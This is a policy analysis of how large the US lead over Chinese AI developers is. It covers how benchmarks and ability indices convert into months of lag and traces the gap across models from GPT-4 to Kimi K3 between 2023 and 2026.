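# Whether US adversaries are closer to American frontier AI than policymakers admit

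## The countries, the developers and the terms

American companies have built most of the world's strongest general-purpose AI models, and much of US security policy is based on the assumption that they are ahead of developers in China and other rival states. Officials cite this lead when they limit chip exports, argue against slowing development at home, and plan for a period when only the United States and its allies have some new capability. The length of the lead is disputed, as is the accuracy of officials' descriptions of it.

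The length of the lead matters because policies take time to work. Suppose the government wants to keep a model with strong hacking skills from the public until software companies have repaired the flaws it can find, and the repairs take six months. A twelve-month lead leaves enough time to finish them before any rival has an equal model, but with a three-month lead a rival will have one when the repairs are half done. The government would then do better to speed up the repairs or seek an agreement with the rival.

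The size of the American lead also matters for proposals to slow AI development as a whole. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, warns that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. President Trump also argued from the lead, but he rejected any slowdown because he thought the country must not lose its advantage, as *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports. Neither the White House nor the companies seem to have settled how large a lead would be enough. When Qian asked people in Washington, as she describes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, nobody had a clear answer. She inferred from the policies on offer that the working answer was "the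 larger, the better".

Chinese developers make part of their progress by following American ones, so they would have less to follow if the Americans slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes for this reason that a slowdown would shrink the US lead less than many people think. If that is right, the size of the lead in months does not by itself determine how much of a slowdown a country can risk.

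### The states

Congress and the federal agencies keep several lists of hostile states, and the lists differ slightly. Congress defined a "covered nation" as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in a provision of the U.S. Code (2022) on magnets, tungsten and similar materials. The Commerce Department's *Determination of foreign adversaries*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the same four, with Hong Kong and Macau counted as part of China, and adds Cuba and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The Justice Department's *Determination of countries of concern*, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the four plus Cuba and Venezuela itself under its rules restricting transfers of Americans' personal data. Each list applies only to its own set of rules.

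China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are on all three lists. The US intelligence agencies also treated them as enduring threats in their annual assessment of March 2026, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Other countries are named only for some subjects. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, added Pakistan when she discussed states developing new missile systems (Gabbard, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026).

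Most of the evidence on AI concerns China because it has the developers. The intelligence agencies call it "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI, and Chinese companies release models that outsiders can test. The other three states have no developer of comparable standing, so the question for them is mostly what they can obtain and use. They may obtain some of it from one another. ThePrint's *US annual threat assessment focuses on Iran, Pakistan, China and Russia* (2026) reported the 2026 assessment's finding that selective cooperation among the four strengthens the threat each poses.

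### How developers make and run a model

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the preceding text. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it calculates each prediction. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Training sets a model's weights. The training software feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. It repeats this trillions of times. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which has about one trillion weights, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

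Post-training follows this first stage, which is called pre-training. The model attempts tasks such as writing a working program, and the developer reinforces the attempts that succeed. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026, with pre-training's share falling from 67 to 7 per cent.

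Running a trained model is called inference. The weights no longer change, but every token of an answer needs a new calculation. A common rule of thumb is that each token takes two arithmetic operations per weight in use. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts, so each token takes roughly 64 billion operations. A developer pays for training once per model but pays for inference every time a user asks a question.

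Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes mostly from specialised chips, and US export controls restrict their sale to Chinese buyers. Luong puts the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic calls compute "the most important ingredient" in developing the strongest models. Anthropic has an interest in saying so because it competes with Chinese developers, but Luong also credits the American position partly to compute.

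A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The date matters because the frontier moves quickly. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released twelve models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. In the same weeks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a widely used ranking, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. A Chinese model that is near the frontier in July can therefore be well behind it by December, even if the model itself has not become worse.

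Developers also differ in what they do with the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and sells access through an app, or through an interface that customers' software can call. It can refuse a customer, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can then recall them, and anyone with the necessary chips can run the model, including a ministry in Moscow. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights by the end of the month. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026) discusses the release at length.

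Luong points out that most models described as open are only open-weight, meaning that the developer releases the trained model's numerical weights but keeps the training data and often the code. Many people call these models "open source", which overstates how much the developer shares. Someone who downloads the weights can run and adapt the model, but does not learn how to build its successor.

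Journalists often describe American models as closed and Chinese models as open, as in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). That is true of most of the leading models, with exceptions on both sides. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, its flagship of November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Some models are also sold only to approved customers. Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its checks, because it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards on hacking and biology. So an American company's most useful system for some purpose may be unavailable to the public.

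### The developers

Five American companies matter most here. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, makes Claude. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Google's DeepMind division, led by Demis Hassabis, builds the Gemini models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, was for years the American exception because it published the weights of its Llama models, with some restrictions, though Amar Ujala counts its latest releases as proprietary. Elon Musk's xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, makes Grok.

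The five are not equals. In September, Alberto argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. Gemini 4 Carbon topped the ranking two months later, which is some evidence against his view.

China's developers include large technology companies and start-ups. Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud provider, is one of the large companies. Luong counts more than 100,000 adapted versions of its Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, unsettled stock markets around the world in January 2025 with its R1 model. It is now moving its software from Nvidia's chips to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Moonshot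 AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models, and its Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-ranking Chinese model in late November 2026.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is an offshoot of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. It released two of them in the summer of 2026, as The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send it controlled American goods. MiniMax specialises in models that write software and carry out long chains of tasks, and it raised $619 million when it went public in Hong Kong. Jiang Daxin, formerly of Microsoft, founded StepFun, which makes the Step models, in Shanghai in 2023. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and Tencent also train their own models.

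China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that argues for more caution in AI development. One reason is that it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download.

### Four meanings of "close"

People who say that China is close to the United States in AI may mean that its best models match the best released American ones on tests, that its developers could build the next, stronger model, or that the country could run such models for very many users at once. They may also be thinking of how its armed forces use AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly separates compute, models and applications, and expects applications to include manufacturing and weapons eventually.

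A country can match a rival on public tests while being far behind in its capacity to build and run models and ahead in military use. Suppose country A owns 100,000 AI chips and country B owns 10,000. A laboratory in B releases a model that does as well as A's best on every public test. Training the next generation, however, takes 40,000 chips for three months. A can do this and still have 60,000 chips to serve its customers. B would need all its chips for a full year, during which it could not run its existing model. But B's army fitted an older, weaker model to its drone units two years ago, while A's army is still negotiating a contract.

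Test results are the easiest of the four to observe, but they cover only models that outsiders can reach. ChinaTalk argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their most capable systems for a while, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Comparing released models may therefore make the American position look weaker than it is. Developers can also prepare a model for the tests. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that models that learn from other models can resemble pupils drilled for an exam, whose scores overstate their understanding.

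Matching today's American models also doesn't show that a country could build the next ones. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides in the leader's slipstream. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt methods that an American company has already paid to prove, and buy the same training material later at a lower price. On that view, a good part of their strength depends on American companies being ahead. Neaher gives more weight to the developers' own resources, and credits Kimi K3 largely to talent, infrastructure and money. The two views lead to different, untested predictions about what would happen if American companies stopped advancing. ChinaTalk's implies that Chinese developers would slow down too, and Neaher's implies that they would take the lead.

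Estimates of who could build the next model often misjudge the inputs. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which some commentators treat as a decisive advantage in AI. Qian responds that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that power is of little help without advanced chips and memory to turn it into compute. Cheap electricity does make inefficient chips more practical to use.

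Running models at scale draws on the same stock of chips, but the experts disagree about what counts as winning. Luong argues that open-weight models reduce the compute a country needs for useful deployment, and that China, by using them in factories, logistics and robots, will collect real-world data that American companies cannot easily copy. On this view, wide use is itself a route to leadership. Qian regards wide use and frontier capability as separate contests, and thinks Americans who conflate them are needlessly alarmed. Luong's argument depends on factory data improving models or creating an industrial advantage large enough to matter without better models. Neither has happened yet on a scale that would settle the question.

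The 2026 threat assessment stated that AI had influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts. According to DW, Washington believes that whoever controls the most advanced systems will probably dominate militarily as well as economically. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) questions how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances should be left out of the analysis. An army that has connected a year-old model to its sensors and trained its staff to use it may well get more out of AI than one that has the newest model but hasn't connected it to its systems.

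## How a lead in AI is measured in months

To estimate the American lead in months, evaluators test many models on many tasks and calculate an ability score for each model. They then plot each country's best score against release dates and measure how much earlier the American line reached the level of the rival's latest model. Every step involves choices, and a different choice can change the estimate by several months.

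### From test results to ability scores

The tasks come in sets known as benchmarks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, fitted the overall scores in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) to data from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. In some benchmarks, models repair real software, while in others they answer graduate-level science questions or solve problems from school mathematics competitions. A plain average of the results would be misleading, because scoring 60 per cent on a hard benchmark can require more ability than scoring 95 per cent on an easy one.

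CAISI therefore uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It assigns an ability to every model and a difficulty to every task, then looks for the set of numbers that best fits the record of successes and failures. A task that only the strongest models solve ends up with a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks ends up with a high ability. On the scale of CAISI's charts, a model with ability A solves a task of difficulty D with probability

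P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400))

When a task's difficulty equals a model's ability, the model succeeds half the time, which is odds of 1 to 1. Every 400 points of extra ability multiply the odds of success by 10, so 200 points multiply them by the square root of 10, or about 3.16. A model 200 points better therefore has odds of 3.16 to 1 on the same task and succeeds about 76 per cent of the time (3.16 divided by 4.16). Another 200 points bring the odds to 10 to 1, or 91 per cent.

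The research institute Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on the same idea, but fits it to scores on whole benchmarks. Epoch gives each benchmark a difficulty (the ability a model needs to score 50 per cent) and a slope (how sharply scores rise with ability). CAISI's version gives every task the same slope. The two scales use different units, so their points are not interchangeable.

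### From ability scores to months

A country's frontier on a given day is the best score any of its models has reached by then. Plotted over time, the frontier rises in steps, one each time a new model beats the country's previous best.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3 in a table by Epoch AI. The American frontier reached 156.2 on 5 February with GPT-5.3 Codex and 158.6 on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro. Kimi K3's lag behind the American frontier is therefore 5.3 months if counted from GPT-5.3 Codex, or 4.4 months if counted from GPT-5.4 Pro. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives an estimate of mid-February for when the frontier reached 157.3, which makes the lag 4.9 months.

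In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) prefers to fit a smooth trend to each country's frontier and measure the distance between the trends. Using a preliminary score for Kimi K3, this method gave a gap of about six months. Trend lines reduce the effect of arbitrary release dates, but they also hide sudden changes, so a rival that really had caught up would at first look like an outlier. CAISI also fits straight lines, starting from OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason at length before answering.

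The scores also have margins of error. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. American models passed the bottom of that range in early December 2025 and the top in late March 2026. The lag could therefore be from just under four months to just over seven, even before allowing for errors in the American scores.

All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A policymaker who wants to know how long a new American capability will stay exclusive needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. scaling01 estimated in July that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April launch, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. That is about twice the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3, and the forecast depends on both trends continuing.

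### Why a 3 per cent gap can mean half a year

Many of the best-known comparisons use percentages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Mint reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent in October, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. On LiveBench, one of the benchmarks behind Bloomberg's analysis, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8 per cent of Anthropic's score.

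Converting a gap in test scores into months requires knowing how fast the leaders' scores rise. If the best score on a test climbs by 0.4 points a month, a gap of 2.3 points is nearly six months of progress. If it climbs by 2 points a month, the same gap is little more than one month.

The percentage gap also depends on the zero point of the ECI, which is arbitrary. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, it was 5.2 points behind the best American model on Epoch's list, Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. That gap is also about 3 per cent, while the lag was about five months. If Epoch added 1,000 to every score, no predictions would change, but the percentage gap would shrink to less than half of one per cent.

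Differences in scores shrink further near the top of a test. On a task that the weaker model solves 50 per cent of the time, a model with a 200-point advantage on CAISI's scale succeeds 76 per cent of the time, a gap of 26 percentage points. If the weaker model solves the task 90 per cent of the time, the same advantage adds fewer than 7 percentage points, and at 98 per cent it adds less than 1.5.

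CAISI's results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 show how near-perfect scores can hide a gap between models. On a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1. On PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. Item response theory helps because it works with odds, but it can't recover a difference that two near-perfect scores no longer show.

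Benchmarks saturate quickly. Stanford HAI found that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped three benchmarks because they were saturated, including a mathematics exam on which GPT-5.2 scored 96.9 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 96.7.

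The ceiling explains only part of the LiveBench result. Scores of 81 and 83 leave room for a better model to score higher, and DeepSeek's model was nearly as good on those questions. The choice of questions probably matters more. In late October the same DeepSeek model scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's index, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

### Epoch's eight points and four months

Epoch compared the best open-weight model with the best model of any kind on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The strongest open-weight models in that period, such as Kimi K2.6, were Chinese and the strongest closed ones were American, so the comparison also roughly indicates the gap between the two countries. It leaves out Chinese models that are available only as a service.

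Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 ECI points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11, and an average lag of four months. These figures seem inconsistent, because Epoch also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes almost seven months. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

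Most of the discrepancy comes from what Epoch counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch looks for the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better than that day's leading open-weight model. To judge significance, it draws random samples from its benchmark results and refits the index to each one. An open-weight model has caught up with an older leader if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples, even if it loses in all the others.

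When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose from four months to six. The last month or so is small enough to be an effect of averaging, since the frontier moves in jumps and the rate of 14 points a year covers a much longer period than these five months. Six months is the better central estimate. Four months is a more cautious figure, the largest lag the data can establish with confidence. Anyone comparing Epoch's figure with another organisation's needs to know whether it is the central estimate or the cautious one.

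### How the make-up of an index changes the gap

Unlike Epoch and CAISI, Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average of benchmark scores, called the Intelligence Index, and chooses the weights itself. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions of the index in 2026 alone. When the company changed its grading models in August, most scores moved by less than a point (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but version 5, released in late October, had a large effect.

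On 26 October, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, 3 points behind the leading American model. A month later, Tom's Hardware reported a score of 47 for Kimi and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. It attributed the change to both the new method and new American models. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) lets readers separate the two effects, because it gives the gap before and after the revision, when the newer American models had not yet entered the ranking.

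| Date (2026) | Version of the index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Leading model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October | 4.3.2 | 55 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 3 |
| Late October | 5.0 | 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 12 |
| Late November | 5.0.1 | 47 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 18 |

The gap grew by 15 points, but 9 of those came from the change of method and don't reflect any change in the models. New American releases raised the top score by 7 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score rose by one point, which narrowed the gap slightly, perhaps because Artificial Analysis regraded a physics benchmark in November.

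HLE-Diamond, a new benchmark of 1,000 hard questions, carries a tenth of the index's total weight. Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent on it and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37, which accounts for about 3 points of difference on the index. Artificial Analysis also moved 60 per cent of the weight to questions that are private or have hidden answers, and ITHome concludes that the revision reduced scores that developers had inflated by training for public tests.

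That may well be true, but the company changed the tests' secrecy, difficulty and subject matter at once, so there is no way to tell how much each change contributed to the 9 points. Some results also suggest that inflated scores aren't the whole explanation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark published the same day as the new index, against 25.7 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work.

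The choice of index had made a similar difference in the summer. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5 on its index. scaling01 converted these scores into a lag of about 1.5 months, compared with about five on the ECI. scaling01 considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability, because it gave 58 per cent of its weight to agents and short coding problems and did not adjust for how hard each benchmark was. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index, modelled on the ECI, for comparing models from different years.

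### Biases in both directions

Training on public test questions, or on close imitations of them, probably inflates some models' scores more than others'. Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for public ones. This would make Chinese models look closer to the American frontier than they are.

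Developers also choose which of their own results to report. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 points out that the list had little serious mathematics and no tests of long documents, hacking or biology. On FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of research-level problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

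American AI companies, like Chinese ones, tend to report higher benchmark scores than independent testers find. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, compared 194 self-reported scores with independent results for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with no statistically significant difference between American and Chinese companies. With so few pairs, a modest difference could have been missed, but the data give no reason to distrust only the Chinese figures. SPAR also found that the gap between the two countries ranged from 1.4 to 6.8 per cent depending on the method, so an error of 5 points in one developer's figure could hide the gap or double it.

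Other biases probably work against Chinese models. Artificial Analysis runs its index mainly in English. For AA-Briefcase, an office-work benchmark with 15 per cent of the weight, it uses several AI models as judges so that no model family can favour its own work too much. But all the judges are American (versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini). It is unknown how many points, if any, Chinese models lose as a result.

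Test settings can affect a model's score more than its country of origin does. ITHome reported that Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points on Artificial Analysis's index between its lowest and highest effort settings, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. That gain is larger than the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the November leader. Prompts also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower in mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

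Better tests would still miss unreleased models, because Epoch can score a model only if enough public results exist for it. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, who estimates that it was slightly more capable than Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was released to the public on 9 June. If the February version of Mythos Preview was already that good, Anthropic had this level of ability in-house three and a half months before it was generally available.

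These delays affect the measured lag because evaluators count from release dates. If American companies typically hold a finished model for three months and Chinese companies for one, a measured lag of six months means the models were finished eight months apart. ChinaTalk's observation that Chinese companies release quickly suggests that release dates usually understate the gap. But a Chinese company or ministry could also keep a strong model to itself, and no outside test would detect it.

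### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI chooses the tests that determine how far behind China appears, and it is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip export controls. PortBench, which shows one of the widest gaps, is CAISI's own test and isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether its tasks are fair. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark.

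The argument for a private test is that nobody can train a model on it. Public tests also show a gap, but a smaller one. On SWE-Bench Verified, which measures how well models fix reported faults in real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 81.0 and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1.

A second objection is that the statistical method gives each model one ability score and every task the same slope, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at software gets a middling score that describes neither. CAISI defends this simple method by saying that it predicts results well, and also fits a separate scale for hacking. Giving each task its own slope, as Epoch does for each benchmark, would let the most informative tests count for more, but it would still reduce different skills to one number.

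CAISI also limits how much text a model may process on each long task, so a model that needs more steps may reach the limit before it finishes. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, its text limits and the software through which models use tools. It used Z.ai's recommended settings for GLM-5.2 and reproduced the company's published results on two benchmarks, which is some evidence that it did not handicap the model.

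CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Epoch AI, which is outside government, scores GLM-5.2 at 152.0 points and GPT-5.2 at 153.3, with overlapping margins of error. By those scores, GLM-5.2 is level with GPT-5.2 or slightly below it. The agreement between the two organisations is weaker evidence because both use some of the same public benchmarks, such as the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

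## How far Chinese models have trailed American ones, 2023 to 2026

Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Over the same period, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. That average seems to cover only releases up to December 2025. The evidence for 2026 comes from CAISI's evaluations of single models, Epoch's scores and several private rankings. For the same model, estimates of how far it trails differ by as much as six months.

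### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek R1

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it led the index for roughly a year. The 14-month gap most likely dates from this period, when Chinese developers were still trying to match GPT-4. Epoch AI found that no later model has held the lead for much more than three months.

The lag could halve from fourteen months to seven without Chinese models getting any closer in ability, because the frontier was moving more slowly when the lag was fourteen months. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Fourteen months at the slower pace comes to 7 points, and seven months at the faster pace comes to about 8.

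Some press accounts describe a much longer early lag. DW wrote in 2026 that China had gone from up to five years behind to just a few months behind. No gap on Epoch's index since 2023 comes near five years.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, five weeks after OpenAI's o1. According to 80,000 Hours, DeepSeek claimed that training cost $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest such loss in US stock market history. Investors presumably feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for its chips.

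Epoch gave R1 a score of 139.3, above OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini (136.6, September 2024) but below the full o1 (142.7, December 2024). R1 had passed the American level of four months earlier but was still below that of one month earlier, so the scores don't support many people's conclusion that China had caught up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) even claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that the Chinese models of summer 2026 could do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

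### The second half of 2025

Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3 on 25 July 2025 that scored 145.3 on the index. This placed it between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March and OpenAI's o3 from April, so it was three to four months behind. Chinese progress then stalled. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in September, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 in December all scored between 144.6 and 145.3. American models kept improving, with xAI's Grok 4 scoring 147.4 in July and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scoring 154.0 in November. By early December the lag had grown to about eight months.

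China's lag grows by a month every month until a Chinese developer releases a better model, so it is smallest when measured on release day.

CAISI found a wide gap when it evaluated DeepSeek in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, the open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 at 35 per cent lower cost. CAISI did not express the gap in months.

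CAISI tested only DeepSeek, which probably made China look further behind than it was. DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 138.5 on Epoch's index, between o1-mini and o1. That put it eight to 11 months behind American models when it came out in August. Alibaba's July model scored almost 7 points higher. The two models' margins of error just overlap, but Alibaba's was probably stronger.

In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks. It called Kimi the most capable Chinese model when it was released, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. CAISI again did not estimate how many months Kimi was behind American models, and the results imply a different lag for each subject. On one of two sets of competition mathematics, Kimi scored 93.1 per cent and GPT-5, which was three months older, scored 91.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, Kimi scored 56.2 per cent and Opus 4, which Anthropic had released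 more than five months earlier, scored 66.7.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI (2026) estimated that in April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. It tested the model on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance so that it could not pick them by their results, and it gave each of the five subjects equal weight.

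V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's ability scale, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared their costs.

By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's. In CAISI's data, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics sets and on one of the two science benchmarks. It trailed most on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private, where it was 17 points behind, and on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished software test, where it was 16 points behind.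 ARC-AGI-2 was the only one of the nine benchmarks to test abstract reasoning, so it carried as much weight as the three mathematics sets together.

Two months later, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. But part of the narrowing from eight months to six may come from the choice of tests, because the GLM-5.2 assessment lists no benchmark of abstract reasoning. On each of its seven benchmarks outside hacking, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about 2 points of each other, with V4 Pro ahead on two. Those differences look too small to reflect the four months of American progress between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

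In the same assessment, the gap varies from test to test. The table compares GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74.5 | 83.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 75.3 | 89.6 |
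| PortBench (software) | Unpublished | 41.7 | 80.1 |

Measured in odds, Mythos Preview's advantage was about 2.8 to 1 on SWE-Bench Verified and 5.6 to 1 on PortBench, so the ceiling on scores doesn't account for the wider gap on PortBench.

One possible explanation is that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on public tests or close imitations of them. Whether or not it did, the large gap on PortBench may reflect a real difference in ability that easier tests hide. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, scored 73 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified and 41 per cent on PortBench, almost the same as GLM-5.2, so PortBench seems to be hard for weaker models from either country.

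### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the next day that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena, a site where users compare two models' outputs and vote for the better one. Front-end coding means building the part of a website or app that people see, so the votes partly reward attractive design. On Arena's broader text leaderboard, Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 per cent less.

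Kimi K3 had matched the best American models at one popular kind of work, but other tests gave less support to the headline. By scaling01's count, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and Fable 5 on 12. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind the same two models. Epoch's score placed it level overall with American models from February and March, four to five months earlier.

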